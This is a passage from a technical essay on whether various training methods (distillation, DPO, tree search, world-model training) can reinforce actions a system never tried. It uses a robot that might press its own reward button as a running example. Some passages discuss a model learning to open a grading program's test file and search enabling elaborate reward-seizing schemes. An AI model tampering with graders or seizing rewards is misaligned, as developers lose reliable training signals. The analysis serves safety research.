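With a push of 0.00008 per visit and a learning rate of 0.1, pressing becomes the more likely action only after about 62,500 desk visits, more than the robot will make. Ciosek and Whiteson's critic is on-policy, so it values the walk to the desk at what the robot usually gets there, which is almost nothing. Walking therefore becomes rarer, as it did under REINFORCE, and the 20 or so desk visits in the first 10,000 episodes raise the logit for pressing by only 0.00016 in total. Q-learning with the same estimate of 8 gave walking a target of 7.2, because it assumes a press at the end of the walk. For this robot, that assumption matters much more than whether the update includes untried actions.

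The method is meant to reduce noise. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that their estimate varies less than the sampled one, and the method learned better than existing methods on six simulated control tasks. Part of that noise is the chance that a rare action is not sampled. The sampled-behavior argument relies on that chance, but developers have ordinary engineering reasons to remove it.

A version that takes less computation draws a few extra actions in each situation instead of summing over all of them. In *On All-Action Policy Gradients*, Nauman and Cygan (2022) measured the sources of noise in six simulated tasks and found that the policy's own randomness accounted for about 90 percent of it on average. The extra actions can be scored by trying them in the environment, which takes many more environment steps, or with a Q-network, which is trained on only one action per situation and may score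 the others inaccurately. Nauman and Cygan instead scored them with a learned model of the environment, which worked better than both a Q-network and ordinary PPO.

If the robot sampled ten extra actions on each of 1,000 desk visits, the chance that at least one of those extra actions was a press would be about 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for a real press. An update could then reinforce pressing because of a sampled press that the robot never carried out.

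### Following the critic's slope

When actions are continuous, such as how hard to push, a critic can also indicate which small change to an action would raise its estimated value. DDPG, TD3 and SAC, three widely used methods for controlling robots, train the policy this way. In the simplest case the policy outputs a single action $\pi(s)$, and the update follows

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\right]$$

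The first factor converts a change in the action into a change in the weights, and the second is the slope of the critic's estimate at the current action.

Suppose the robot at the desk chooses how hard to push the button, which works only above 6 newtons. So far it has pushed with about 1 newton. Every force sampled around 1 newton earns the same reward of 0, so REINFORCE's updates would not favor pushing harder. But if a critic has generalized from stiff buttons in other rooms, its estimates might rise by 0.5 for each extra newton. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update then raises the force by 0.05 newtons. If the slope stays the same, the policy reaches 6 newtons after 100 updates, however unlikely it originally was to push that hard.

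As in Q-learning, real attempts at 2 and 3 newtons would correct the critic. With fixed data, or many updates between attempts, the policy can change a lot without this correction.

The slope is also less reliable than the estimate itself. Ciosek and Whiteson note that the theory assumes the critic's slope is accurate, but developers train critics for accurate values. A critic whose error is $0.1\sin(20a)$ is always within 0.1 of the truth, yet its slope can be off by 2, four times the real-looking slope in the earlier example. The policy follows the slope until the critic's estimates stop rising, so it tends to settle on actions the critic overestimates. This selects for extrapolation error much as the maximum in Q-learning does, and it misled the passive DDPG agents in Fujimoto and colleagues' hopping experiments.

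SAC keeps the policy random by computing each action from the network's output and a random number, a technique called reparameterization. The critic's slope can then still be used to update the network's weights. SAC draws a new random number for the update, so the action it evaluates is usually one the robot never took. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. This reduces overestimation but doesn't help when both estimates are too high.

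These methods search only near the policy's current action. If the critic's estimates dip between 1 and 4 newtons, the policy stays near 1 newton, even if the critic correctly outputs 10 for a push of 6 newtons. Taking the maximum over all forces would select 6 newtons. These methods can therefore move the policy toward an action the robot has never tried, but only if the critic's estimates rise all the way from the current action to that one.

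### Training on fixed preference pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model without a critic or a separate reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people or another model mark which answer is better. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

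where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. No other answer appears in it.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO For LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates the consequence with a counterexample. A model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three answers, and the only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. Training is meant to give the first answer all the probability. But a model that gives the first answer 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9 has an equally low loss, because in both cases the first answer is infinitely more likely than the second. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which would rule out an answer that started at exactly zero.

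This shows that the loss allows such a result, but training might still not lead there. If each answer had its own logit, an update would raise the logit of the preferred answer, lower that of the rejected one by the same amount, and leave the others alone. For a small step of size $\delta$, the log-probability of every other answer would change by

$$-\delta\,(\pi(y^+)-\pi(y^-))$$

So if designers prefer tidying to idling, the robot also becomes less likely to walk to the desk. If they prefer idling, which is currently rarer than tidying, every action outside the pair becomes more likely, including untried ones. In the three-answer example, the first answer immediately becomes the most likely, and the third never becomes more likely than it was at the start.

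Real models share weights between answers, and in them the effect can be large. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a single prompt whose preferred and rejected answers were one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, although it was not in the training pair and nobody had rated it.

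A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying an internal vector for the text so far with a vector $W_v$ for the token. A DPO update moves the internal vector in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, so the logit of any other token $v$ changes in proportion to

$$W_v\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})$$

"No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusal and may happen to line up with "Yes".

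The same thing can happen with full answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They traced the drop to pairs whose two answers have similar internal vectors. Removing those pairs from the training data prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.

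Later work disagrees about how much of this is due to the fixed data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of it to the loss, because the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers fell steadily during training. This is weak evidence on its own, since two particular long answers have almost no probability to begin with, and the paper has to assume that similar answers became rarer too. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealized assumptions, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same best policies, however little of the space of answers the data cover. Reinforcement learning still tends to do better in practice. Swamy and colleagues think this is because a rule for judging answers is often simpler to learn than a policy for writing them.

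DPO is therefore an exception to the premise that updates strengthen only what the system has done, but this exception wouldn't particularly favor seizing a reward. An answer outside the pair becomes more likely because of how the network represents it, regardless of the reward it would earn. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the probability moves mainly to answers that were already likely, which is another reason a one-in-100,000 strategy is unlikely to benefit. However, training on fixed pairs never generates the answer that gained, so no rating corrects the mistake.

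### Learning from a teacher's whole distribution

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then computes its own probability for each token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, the method resembles reinforcement learning, and many developers implement it as a policy gradient.

The usual measure of the gap at each point is the reverse KL divergence. If the student gives token $v$ a probability of $p(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q(v)$, this is

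$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The most common version of on-policy distillation, according to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), uses only the token the student sampled and takes $\log q(y)/p(y)$ as that token's advantage. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out the resulting change in the logits for a closely related loss. As in REINFORCE, only the sampled token gets direct credit.

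The full-vocabulary version computes the whole sum. It pushes the logit of every token, sampled or not, by

$$p(v)\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}+\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Suppose a teacher robot presses the button on half of its visits to the desk, and the student presses it on one in 100,000. When the student goes back, the sampled-token version raises the logit for pressing by only 0.000007, a side effect of the teacher being less likely than the student to go back. The full version raises it by about 0.0001, sixteen times as much, and doesn't require the student to press. The increase is still small because the formula multiplies by the student's own probability of pressing.

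Developers can instead use the forward KL divergence, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which averages over the teacher's choices. The push on each logit is then $q(v)-p(v)$, or 0.5 for pressing. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate logit for each action, the student presses a tenth of the time after about 95 visits, compared with about 48,000 under the full reverse version. Sampling doesn't restore the protection. For forward KL, the sampled experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) draw the token to be scored from the teacher, so pressing would come up on half of all visits even if the student never pressed.

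A teacher can also train the student to walk to the desk. If the teacher walks there 90 percent of the time and splits the rest equally between tidying and idling, the full reverse version raises the logit for walking by 0.41 per episode, whereas the exact reward gradient lowered it by 0.07. The student doesn't need to learn for itself that walking leads to reward later, because the teacher's probabilities already reflect this.

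Distillation can also protect against a reward the designers didn't intend. Suppose the teacher presses only once in a billion visits, and the student happens to press and receives a reward of 10. REINFORCE would strongly reinforce the press. Pure distillation doesn't use the reward and gives the press an advantage of about −9. Whether a student learns an extreme strategy through distillation therefore depends on whether the teacher has learned it. A teacher trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may have found the strategy by sampling, and can then pass it on to a student that would never have found it on its own.

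### Who uses which version

Xiaomi uses the sampled-token version. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate teachers with reinforcement learning, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then distilling them into one student. By default, the student's advantage also includes a reward term for the final outcome, so an unintended reward can reinforce a behavior the student samples even if the teacher's signal discourages it. Shao and colleagues report that Kimi K3, another large open model, also uses the sampled token and clips its reward for stability.

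For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialists with GRPO, then replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten teachers. It computed the reverse KL divergence over the full vocabulary because the sampled-token estimate was noisy and often made training unstable. Because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek had to store the teachers' internal states and reconstruct their probabilities when needed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also compares probabilities over the full vocabulary, using five teachers that handle images as well as text.

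*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also lists Qwen3 and GLM-5 among the models trained with some form of on-policy distillation, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. The sampled-behavior argument therefore applies better to the reinforcement learning stage of some current models than to their training as a whole.

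Experiments suggest that rare tokens contribute little to ordinary distillation. Li, Zuo and colleagues compared the tokens that the student and teacher each rated most likely. In successful runs, the overlap between the two sets rose from 72 to 91 percent, and the shared tokens held 97 to 99 percent of the probability. Training on the shared tokens alone worked as well as training on all of the student's top tokens. This fits the reverse KL formula, in which a token's effect on the update shrinks as the student assigns it less probability.

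Even so, a teacher can change a student a great deal without any reward. In another of their experiments, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model before that training. Distillation returned the student almost exactly to its earlier performance. A larger teacher, which scored slightly higher than the student, had nearly the same effect.

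### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can be the same model with extra information in its prompt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a correct solution and has the student solve the problem without it. The method then compares their full next-token distributions at each token of the student's answer. In the paper's comparison run, more than half of GRPO's batches soon provided no signal because the rewards were identical, but the model could still learn from such problems through self-distillation.

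Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026) train a model with whatever feedback the environment gives, such as an error message from a failed program. The model writes an answer, receives the feedback, and computes how likely each next token would have been if it had seen the feedback first. Tokens that become more likely get a positive advantage, whether or not the model wrote them. Hübotter and colleagues describe this as a policy gradient algorithm, and it needs only small changes to standard training code.

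On recent competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent with this method and 41.2 percent with GRPO. A comparison of three ways of assigning credit from the same feedback tested how much the untaken tokens contributed. Crediting the 100 most likely tokens at each point worked better than crediting one token, which worked better than giving the whole answer a single score. The single score still beat GRPO, so the feedback itself explains part of the gain. The method depends on a capable model, and it did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

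The most important test for the sampled-behavior argument used programming problems that the starting model solved less than 3 percent of the time even with 64 attempts. GRPO can't improve on such a problem until it samples a correct answer. Self-distillation updated the model after each failure and reached the same chance of a first success in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. These updates made a correct answer more likely before the model had produced one.

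Error messages could have the same effect on a strategy the designers don't want, so the lack of a successful attempt no longer guarantees that training won't reinforce it. If a message reveals where the grading program keeps its tests, the copy that sees it may assign a higher probability to opening that file, and training would pass this on to the student before any tampering had succeeded. The effect is limited because a token outside the student's top 100 gets no separate credit, and a model trained not to tamper may ignore the hint.

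The table compares these methods with REINFORCE and Q-learning. "Directly" excludes gains that come only from shared weights or from probabilities having to add up to 1.

| Method | Whose samples | What scores them | Can an untried action gain directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO | The policy's own | Reward, often compared with a baseline | No |
| Q-learning | Any policy's | Reward plus the highest estimate for the next situation | Yes, its estimate can raise the actions leading to it |
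| All-action gradient | The policy's own situations, with every action or several extra ones | A critic or a learned model | Yes, in proportion to its probability |
| DDPG, TD3, SAC | Stored situations, with actions from the current policy | The slope of a critic | Yes, if the estimates rise toward it |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of answers | A preference between the two | No, but shared weights can raise it sharply |
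| Distillation, sampled token, reverse KL | The student's own | The teacher's probability for that token | No |
| Distillation, full vocabulary, reverse KL | The student's own | The teacher's whole distribution | Yes, in proportion to the student's probability |
| Distillation, forward KL | The student's own | The teacher's distribution, or tokens drawn from it | Yes, even if the student almost never takes it |
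| Self-distillation | The student's own | The same model with feedback or a solution | Yes, when training compares more than the sampled token |

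## Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero and MuZero train a network to imitate its own policy after lookahead, much as self-distillation trains a model to imitate itself with extra information in its prompt. Before each move, the system explores possible continuations, and training then shifts the network's policy toward the moves the search favored. Oliver Sourbut excluded lookahead when he wrote that an action never tried cannot be reinforced. The exclusion is necessary because search can lead training to reinforce a move the system has never played.

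AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random play and using no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. Two years later, MuZero matched AlphaZero's play without being told the rules and also learned 57 Atari games.

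### How the search works

AlphaZero and MuZero both use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from the current situation, called the root. Each simulation adds one situation to the tree and has four steps.

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the action with the highest score in each situation until it reaches an action it has not yet followed.
2. Expansion. It works out which situation that action leads to and adds the new situation to the tree.
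3. Evaluation. The network outputs a probability for each action in the new situation, called the prior, and an estimate of the situation's value.
4. Backup. The search returns along the path to the root. For every action on the way, it updates the average value and adds one to the number of visits.

The score used in selection decides whether the search ever looks at an untried action. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define it for MuZero as

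$$Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left[c_1+\log\frac{N(s)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the action's average value so far, $P(s,a)$ its prior, $N(s,a)$ its number of visits, and $N(s)$ the total visits to all actions in that situation. MuZero rescales the values so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. An unvisited action starts with a value of 0. The constants are $c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19{,}652$, so the bracket grows only from about 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations.

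The second term is an exploration bonus. It grows as the search visits other actions and shrinks as the search visits this one. The bonus is also proportional to the prior, so if the network gives an action a tiny probability, the search will not visit it for a long time.

Q-learning uses the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Tree search averages over many estimates instead, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel out. This only partly prevents overestimation, because a growing share of the search's visits goes to the action with the highest average.

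### How visit counts train the policy

After 50 simulations in Atari games or 800 in board games, the visit counts at the root become a new policy:

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

During training, the system usually picks its real action at random with these probabilities. It also trains the network's own policy $p$ to match them, by minimizing

$$-\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)\,\log p(a\mid s)$$

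The push on each action's logit is $\pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)-p(a\mid s)$. This is the same update as in distillation with forward KL, with the search as the teacher. The action the system took has no special role in this update, so an action can gain probability because the search favored it, even if the system took a different action.

The value estimate depends more on real events. AlphaZero trains it on the final result of the game. In Atari games, MuZero trains it on the sum of the real rewards from the next ten steps and the search's estimate of what follows. In a long task, a reward that MuZero has predicted but never received can therefore raise the value of much earlier situations, as can happen with bootstrapping in Q-learning.

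The variant MuZero Reanalyze searches stored situations again with the latest network. It takes the policy target from these fresh searches in 80 percent of updates. The policy for a situation can therefore change long after the system last encountered it, without any new experience of it.

Switching off the search after training doesn't remove what the network learned from it. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained Atari network still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone.

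### When the search reaches the button

Suppose the robot has a perfect simulator of its room, including the button's reward, and uses MuZero's formula. At the desk, the priors are 0.99999 for going back and 0.00001 for pressing. Going back is worth 0, and pressing also counts as 0 until the search tries it, so the exploration bonus alone decides. (In the very first simulation every score is 0, and the search is assumed to follow the highest prior.)

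Each visit to "go back" lowers that action's bonus, but the bonus doesn't fall below the one for pressing the button until "go back" has had 99,999 visits. So a search of 50 or 800 simulations never tries the button, even though the simulator would immediately return a reward of 10 for pressing it.

During training, both programs add random noise to the priors at the root to keep exploring. AlphaZero takes three quarters of each prior from the network and one quarter from random numbers that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A smaller parameter concentrates the noise on fewer moves.

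With two actions, the noise raises the prior for pressing to 0.125 on average. The search then tries the button on its seventh simulation, finds the 10, and spends most of its remaining simulations there. After 50 simulations, pressing has 43 visits. So before the robot has moved, the training target for pressing is 0.86, up from 0.00001.

The noise applies only at the root, so it doesn't help when the robot plans from the room. In that search, the desk is one step below the root, and pressing keeps its prior of 0.00001. The search is also unlikely to keep returning to the desk, because tidying has the highest value found so far.

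| Where the search starts | Noise at the root | Prior for pressing | Simulations until the first imagined press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | No | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| Desk | Yes | 0.125 on average | 7 |
| Room | No | 0.00001 | About 5 billion |
| Room | Yes | 0.00001 | About 2.4 billion |

So the robot won't plan the whole scheme from the room at first, but it can still carry it out in two stages. With noise, a typical search of 50 simulations from the room tries walking once, which gives walking a 2 percent chance of being the action the robot takes. If the robot walks, it runs a new search at the desk, with new noise, and finds the button. At the start of training it would press the button about once in 60 episodes, compared with once in a million when it samples from the policy alone. After a few real presses, the value network learns to assign the desk a high value, and searches from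 the room begin to favor walking.

The same formula gives a rough limit on which actions a search can find. If another action has the highest value in the tree, an unvisited action needs a prior of about 13 percent to get a single visit within 50 simulations, and about 3 percent within 800. The search therefore also has an effective support, which is narrow when there are few simulations.

Longer searches can reach actions with lower priors. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and evaluated 80,000 positions per second, or about 4.8 million per move. A search that long would visit an action with a prior of only 1 in 15,000. At the same speed, the robot at the desk would find the button in just over a second without any noise, but from the room it would need about 18 hours. A system that searches longer in use than it did in training can therefore choose actions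 that its training never considered.

### A learned model in place of the rules

AlphaZero searches with the true rules of the game. A program that implements those rules computes each new position, lists the legal moves and determines who has won. AlphaZero's network can therefore misjudge an unfinished game, but the search always has the correct result of each move. Value iteration also uses the true rules, but AlphaZero examines only a tiny part of the possibilities.

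MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the latest observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third part outputs a policy and a value for any hidden state. The search runs entirely on these predictions.

To train the model, MuZero takes a sequence of real experience from memory, starts from its first situation and feeds in the five actions the system actually took. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with the rewards the system later collected, and the predicted policies with the search's visit counts. If the robot has never pressed the button, no sequence in memory contains a press, so training never checks the model's predictions about pressing it.

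MuZero's estimate for pressing therefore comes from generalization, as in Q-learning, but MuZero also chains such predictions. Suppose the button is inside a locked cabinet, and the robot has never unlocked the cabinet, opened it or pressed the button. The model predicts a hidden state for the unlocked cabinet, uses that to predict a hidden state for the open cabinet, and uses that in turn to predict the reward for pressing the button. An error in the first prediction carries over into the rest. MuZero also relies on these predictions at run time, so a wrong one can change what the robot does even before any update.

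The prior offers some protection against such errors. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't mask illegal moves inside MuZero's search tree, because the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training data. But untried moves don't occur in that data either, so the policy learns to give both kinds almost no probability, and the search rarely uses the model to evaluate them. Q-learning has no prior to keep untried actions out of its maximum.

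The learned model can work very well in situations like those it was trained on. In Go, it worked as well as the true rules, even in searches up to 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari games, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly, which Schrittwieser and colleagues think may be due to a less accurate model. Both tests used the kinds of situations that the trained system normally reaches, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the model is after an action that nobody has taken.

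MuZero beat R2D2, a leading Q-learning system, in 42 of the 57 games, but despite its lookahead, it was worse at discovering some distant rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points are hard to reach, MuZero scored 0, as DQN had, while R2D2 averaged 2,061. In Venture, MuZero averaged 0.4 and R2D2 averaged 1,971. A likely reason is that a model trained on games without points predicts no points anywhere, so a search through its predictions finds none.

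### Move 37

The best-known case of a search choosing a very unlikely action comes from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. In March 2016 it played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised commentators and helped it win that game. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

That figure most likely comes from AlphaGo's policy network, which was trained to predict human experts' moves. With 325 empty points on the board, even a player choosing at random would have been about 30 times more likely to play there. A program that imitated experts by sampling from the network would almost never have made the move.

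AlphaGo chose move 37 because its search rated the move highly. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move's estimated value must have been very high to make up for such a low prior. That estimate combined a network's evaluation of positions with the results of quickly playing the game out to the end. AlphaGo selected the move during the game, so no earlier update had to make it more likely.

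Move 37 shows that a search can pick out a rare action when it has the rules and a good way to evaluate the results. It is weaker evidence about plans in the real world, where the system would have to learn both. Modern training can draw hundreds of thousands of samples, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 is not extreme by its standards. Search also isn't the only way to find such moves, since Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won.

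### The exposed king

Search can also keep a system from reaching a reward. In an online debate about what goals trained systems end up with, one participant proposed a counterexample in which developers take a MuZero that already plays chess well and replace its reward. The new reward gives 1 whenever the system sends its king out unprotected toward the enemy pawns, and 0 otherwise. According to the argument, the system never learns to do this because its policy has learned to protect the king and steers the search away from every position that leads there. The reward never appears in the value network's training data, so the network can't learn to predict it.

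A deeper search alone wouldn't change this. Suppose the king needs three moves in a row, each with a prior of 0.001. Even if the network rated all positions equally, the search would distribute visits in proportion to the priors and need about a billion simulations to reach the king's third move, not counting the opponent's replies. MuZero's model would then probably predict no reward, because it was never trained on one. A system like AlphaZero, with the new reward written into its rules, would at least count the reward when the search reached that position.

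Noise is a more serious challenge. With about 30 legal moves, it adds an average of 0.8 percentage points to each move's prior at the root. That is enough for the search to explore many king moves, but while the old value estimates remain, it scores them as losing and selects another move.

Those estimates won't last, however, because winning no longer earns anything. Every game ends with a total reward of 0, so the value network gradually learns to output 0 for every position. Once the values no longer distinguish between moves, the search's visit counts roughly follow the noisy prior. Each time the policy learns to match these counts, it shifts a quarter of the way toward choosing moves at random. After ten rounds, only about 6 percent of its original preferences remain. A player that moves almost at random will expose its king before long, and the reward can then reinforce exposing the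 king.

The counterexample is therefore convincing for a short training run but probably not for a long one with noise. Old preferences could last longer if the values fade unevenly, because rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 makes small leftover differences matter.

The argument would be much more convincing if the developers kept the reward for winning and added a small one for exposing the king. The reward for winning would then maintain the old value estimates, and the search would keep rejecting moves that expose the king. Similarly, under policy gradients, the steady reward for tidying kept the robot away from the desk. In both cases, the protection depends on the system having an alternative that earns a reasonable reward.

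### Searching only sampled actions

Ordinary MuZero lists every possible action in each situation. That is impossible when an action is a precise movement of many joints, or a sentence. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduces Sampled MuZero, which avoids this by drawing $K$ actions in each situation, usually from the policy itself, and searching only among those.

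In Go, which has 362 possible actions, searching 50 sampled ones worked almost as well as searching all of them. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, three samples were nearly enough, but two were too few. These results come from one training run per setting, but they fit the formula. Hubert and colleagues note that ordinary MuZero with a limited number of simulations visits only moves with a high prior anyway.

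With $K=20$ and no noise, the button is among the robot's sampled actions on only one desk visit in 5,000. On all other visits, the search can't try the button, however many simulations it runs. But when the button is in the sample, the search tries it much sooner than it would without sampling. Sampled MuZero corrects each action's prior for how likely the action was to be drawn, and when it samples directly from the policy, each draw gets an equal share. Pressing the button then has a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.00001. The search first tries it after about 20 simulations, and by the 50th, pressing has received about 60 percent of the search's visits.

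Sampled MuZero is in effect a policy-gradient-like method that draws 20 actions per visit instead of one and scores them with a learned model. The robot would therefore get a strong push toward pressing the button on one desk visit in 5,000, compared with one in 100,000 under REINFORCE, and it would not have to actually press it. Hubert and colleagues also add noise to the sampling so that unlikely moves are considered. With that noise, nearly every set of 20 draws at the desk would include pressing the button.

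Learning from samples and learning from search therefore differ only in degree. All these methods depend on which actions are likely under the policy, but they differ in how many candidates they consider and how far ahead they can evaluate them. Researchers have since extended the family. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Stochastic MuZero, which handles environments that involve chance, and LightZero, a toolkit for testing such planners on tasks beyond board games.

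### Search with language models

A language model's vocabulary is too large to search in full at each step, so a search has to use samples or a short list of likely tokens. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1 and reported in 2025 that the attempt was unsuccessful. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and limiting how many the search explored could leave the model stuck with mediocre answers. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value network to judge unfinished reasoning.

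Search has worked better where a computer can check each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in detail in 2025, combines a language model with AlphaZero's approach to write proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. The network proposes steps, and Lean determines the exact result of each, much as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

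If developers extend this approach to other long tasks, they would weaken one of the more reassuring parts of the sampled-behavior argument. A system that samples one action at a time will almost never complete the ten-step strategy, because it has only a one-in-twenty chance of choosing the right action at each step. A search that samples 20 candidates at every step has a 64 percent chance of including the right action each time, and about a 1.2 percent chance of including it at all ten steps.

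The search would benefit from this only if its value estimate scored each right step as progress. Without an estimate that ranks partial plans correctly, it would have to follow about ten trillion branches, which is no better than sampling blindly. How much search adds to the danger of elaborate schemes therefore depends mainly on how accurately the system can evaluate partial plans.

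## Training on imagined trajectories

MuZero uses its learned model to look ahead before each move. Other systems train the policy inside a learned model. The policy chooses actions, the model predicts what would follow, and the learning algorithm updates the policy as if those events had happened. The robot can then learn from a button press that occurred only in the model's predictions.

### Dyna

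Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, summarized early results with Dyna, a family of systems he had introduced in 1990. A Dyna system mixes real experience with hypothetical experience. In one version, each step works like this:

1. For a real experience, the system starts from its current situation. For a hypothetical one, it picks a situation.
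2. The policy chooses an action.
3. The world or the model returns a reward and the next situation.
4. After a real experience, the system updates its model.
5. The system updates its value estimate for the situation. It also makes the action more likely if the result was better than the estimate, and less likely if it was worse.

The fifth step is the same for real and imagined experience. Only actions that the policy chose receive credit, though it may have chosen them only in an imagined trajectory.

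Sutton tested this on a small maze with a reward at the goal. Without hypothetical experience, the system learned one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal. With 100 hypothetical experiences for each real one, it had learned much of the route by halfway through its second trip, and it generally took the shortest path by its fourth.

Whether Dyna can favor an untried action depends on which actions it simulates. Rhodes's lecture slides, *RL* (2020), give a version that simulates only actions the system has already taken in that situation, which is close to experience replay. Sutton let some of his systems also simulate actions they had never tried. Their model assumed that such an action would earn no reward and leave the situation unchanged, but one version added a bonus of $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ to the reward, where $n$ is the number of steps since the system last really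 took the action and $\kappa$ is a small constant.

That bonus can send the robot to the button without any prediction that pressing it will be rewarded. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.001 and the discount factor is 0.9. An imagined press leaves the robot at the desk, where it can imagine pressing again, so the bonuses add up. After about 10,000 steps away from the desk, walking there to press the button has a higher estimated value than tidying.

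Sutton added the bonus because a model can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In one experiment, a short path closed after 1,000 steps, which made the model too optimistic. Both Q-learning versions of Dyna ran into the barrier and found the longer path after about 800 steps. In another experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, which made the model too pessimistic, and only the version with the bonus found the shortcut.

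### How Dreamer works

Danijar Hafner and several colleagues have developed this idea into Dreamer, a series of four systems that learn from images. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, DreamerV3, which repeats the following steps.

First, the robot acts in the real environment by sampling actions from its policy, without looking ahead, and stores what happens. The system then trains a world model on the stored sequences. The model compresses each observation into a short description and learns to predict the next description, the reward and whether the episode continues.

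Next, the system takes situations from its memory and imagines what could follow. The current policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the two continue like this for 16 steps. No real action takes place. A critic learns to estimate the total future reward from each imagined situation, using targets of the form

$$R_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}\right]$$

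where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_{t+1}$ the critic's estimate for the next situation, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the target relies on later predicted rewards. At the end of the rollout, the target is the critic's own estimate, which stands in for everything after that point.

Finally, the system updates the policy in the direction

$$\frac{R_t-v_t}{\max(1,S)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

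and adds a small bonus for randomness. This is the REINFORCE update with an imagined action and a predicted return. $S$ is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, so rare outliers don't affect it. An imagined press with a predicted reward of 10 therefore keeps its full size, even though ordinary returns in the room lie between 0 and 1.

### Which versions use a score-function gradient

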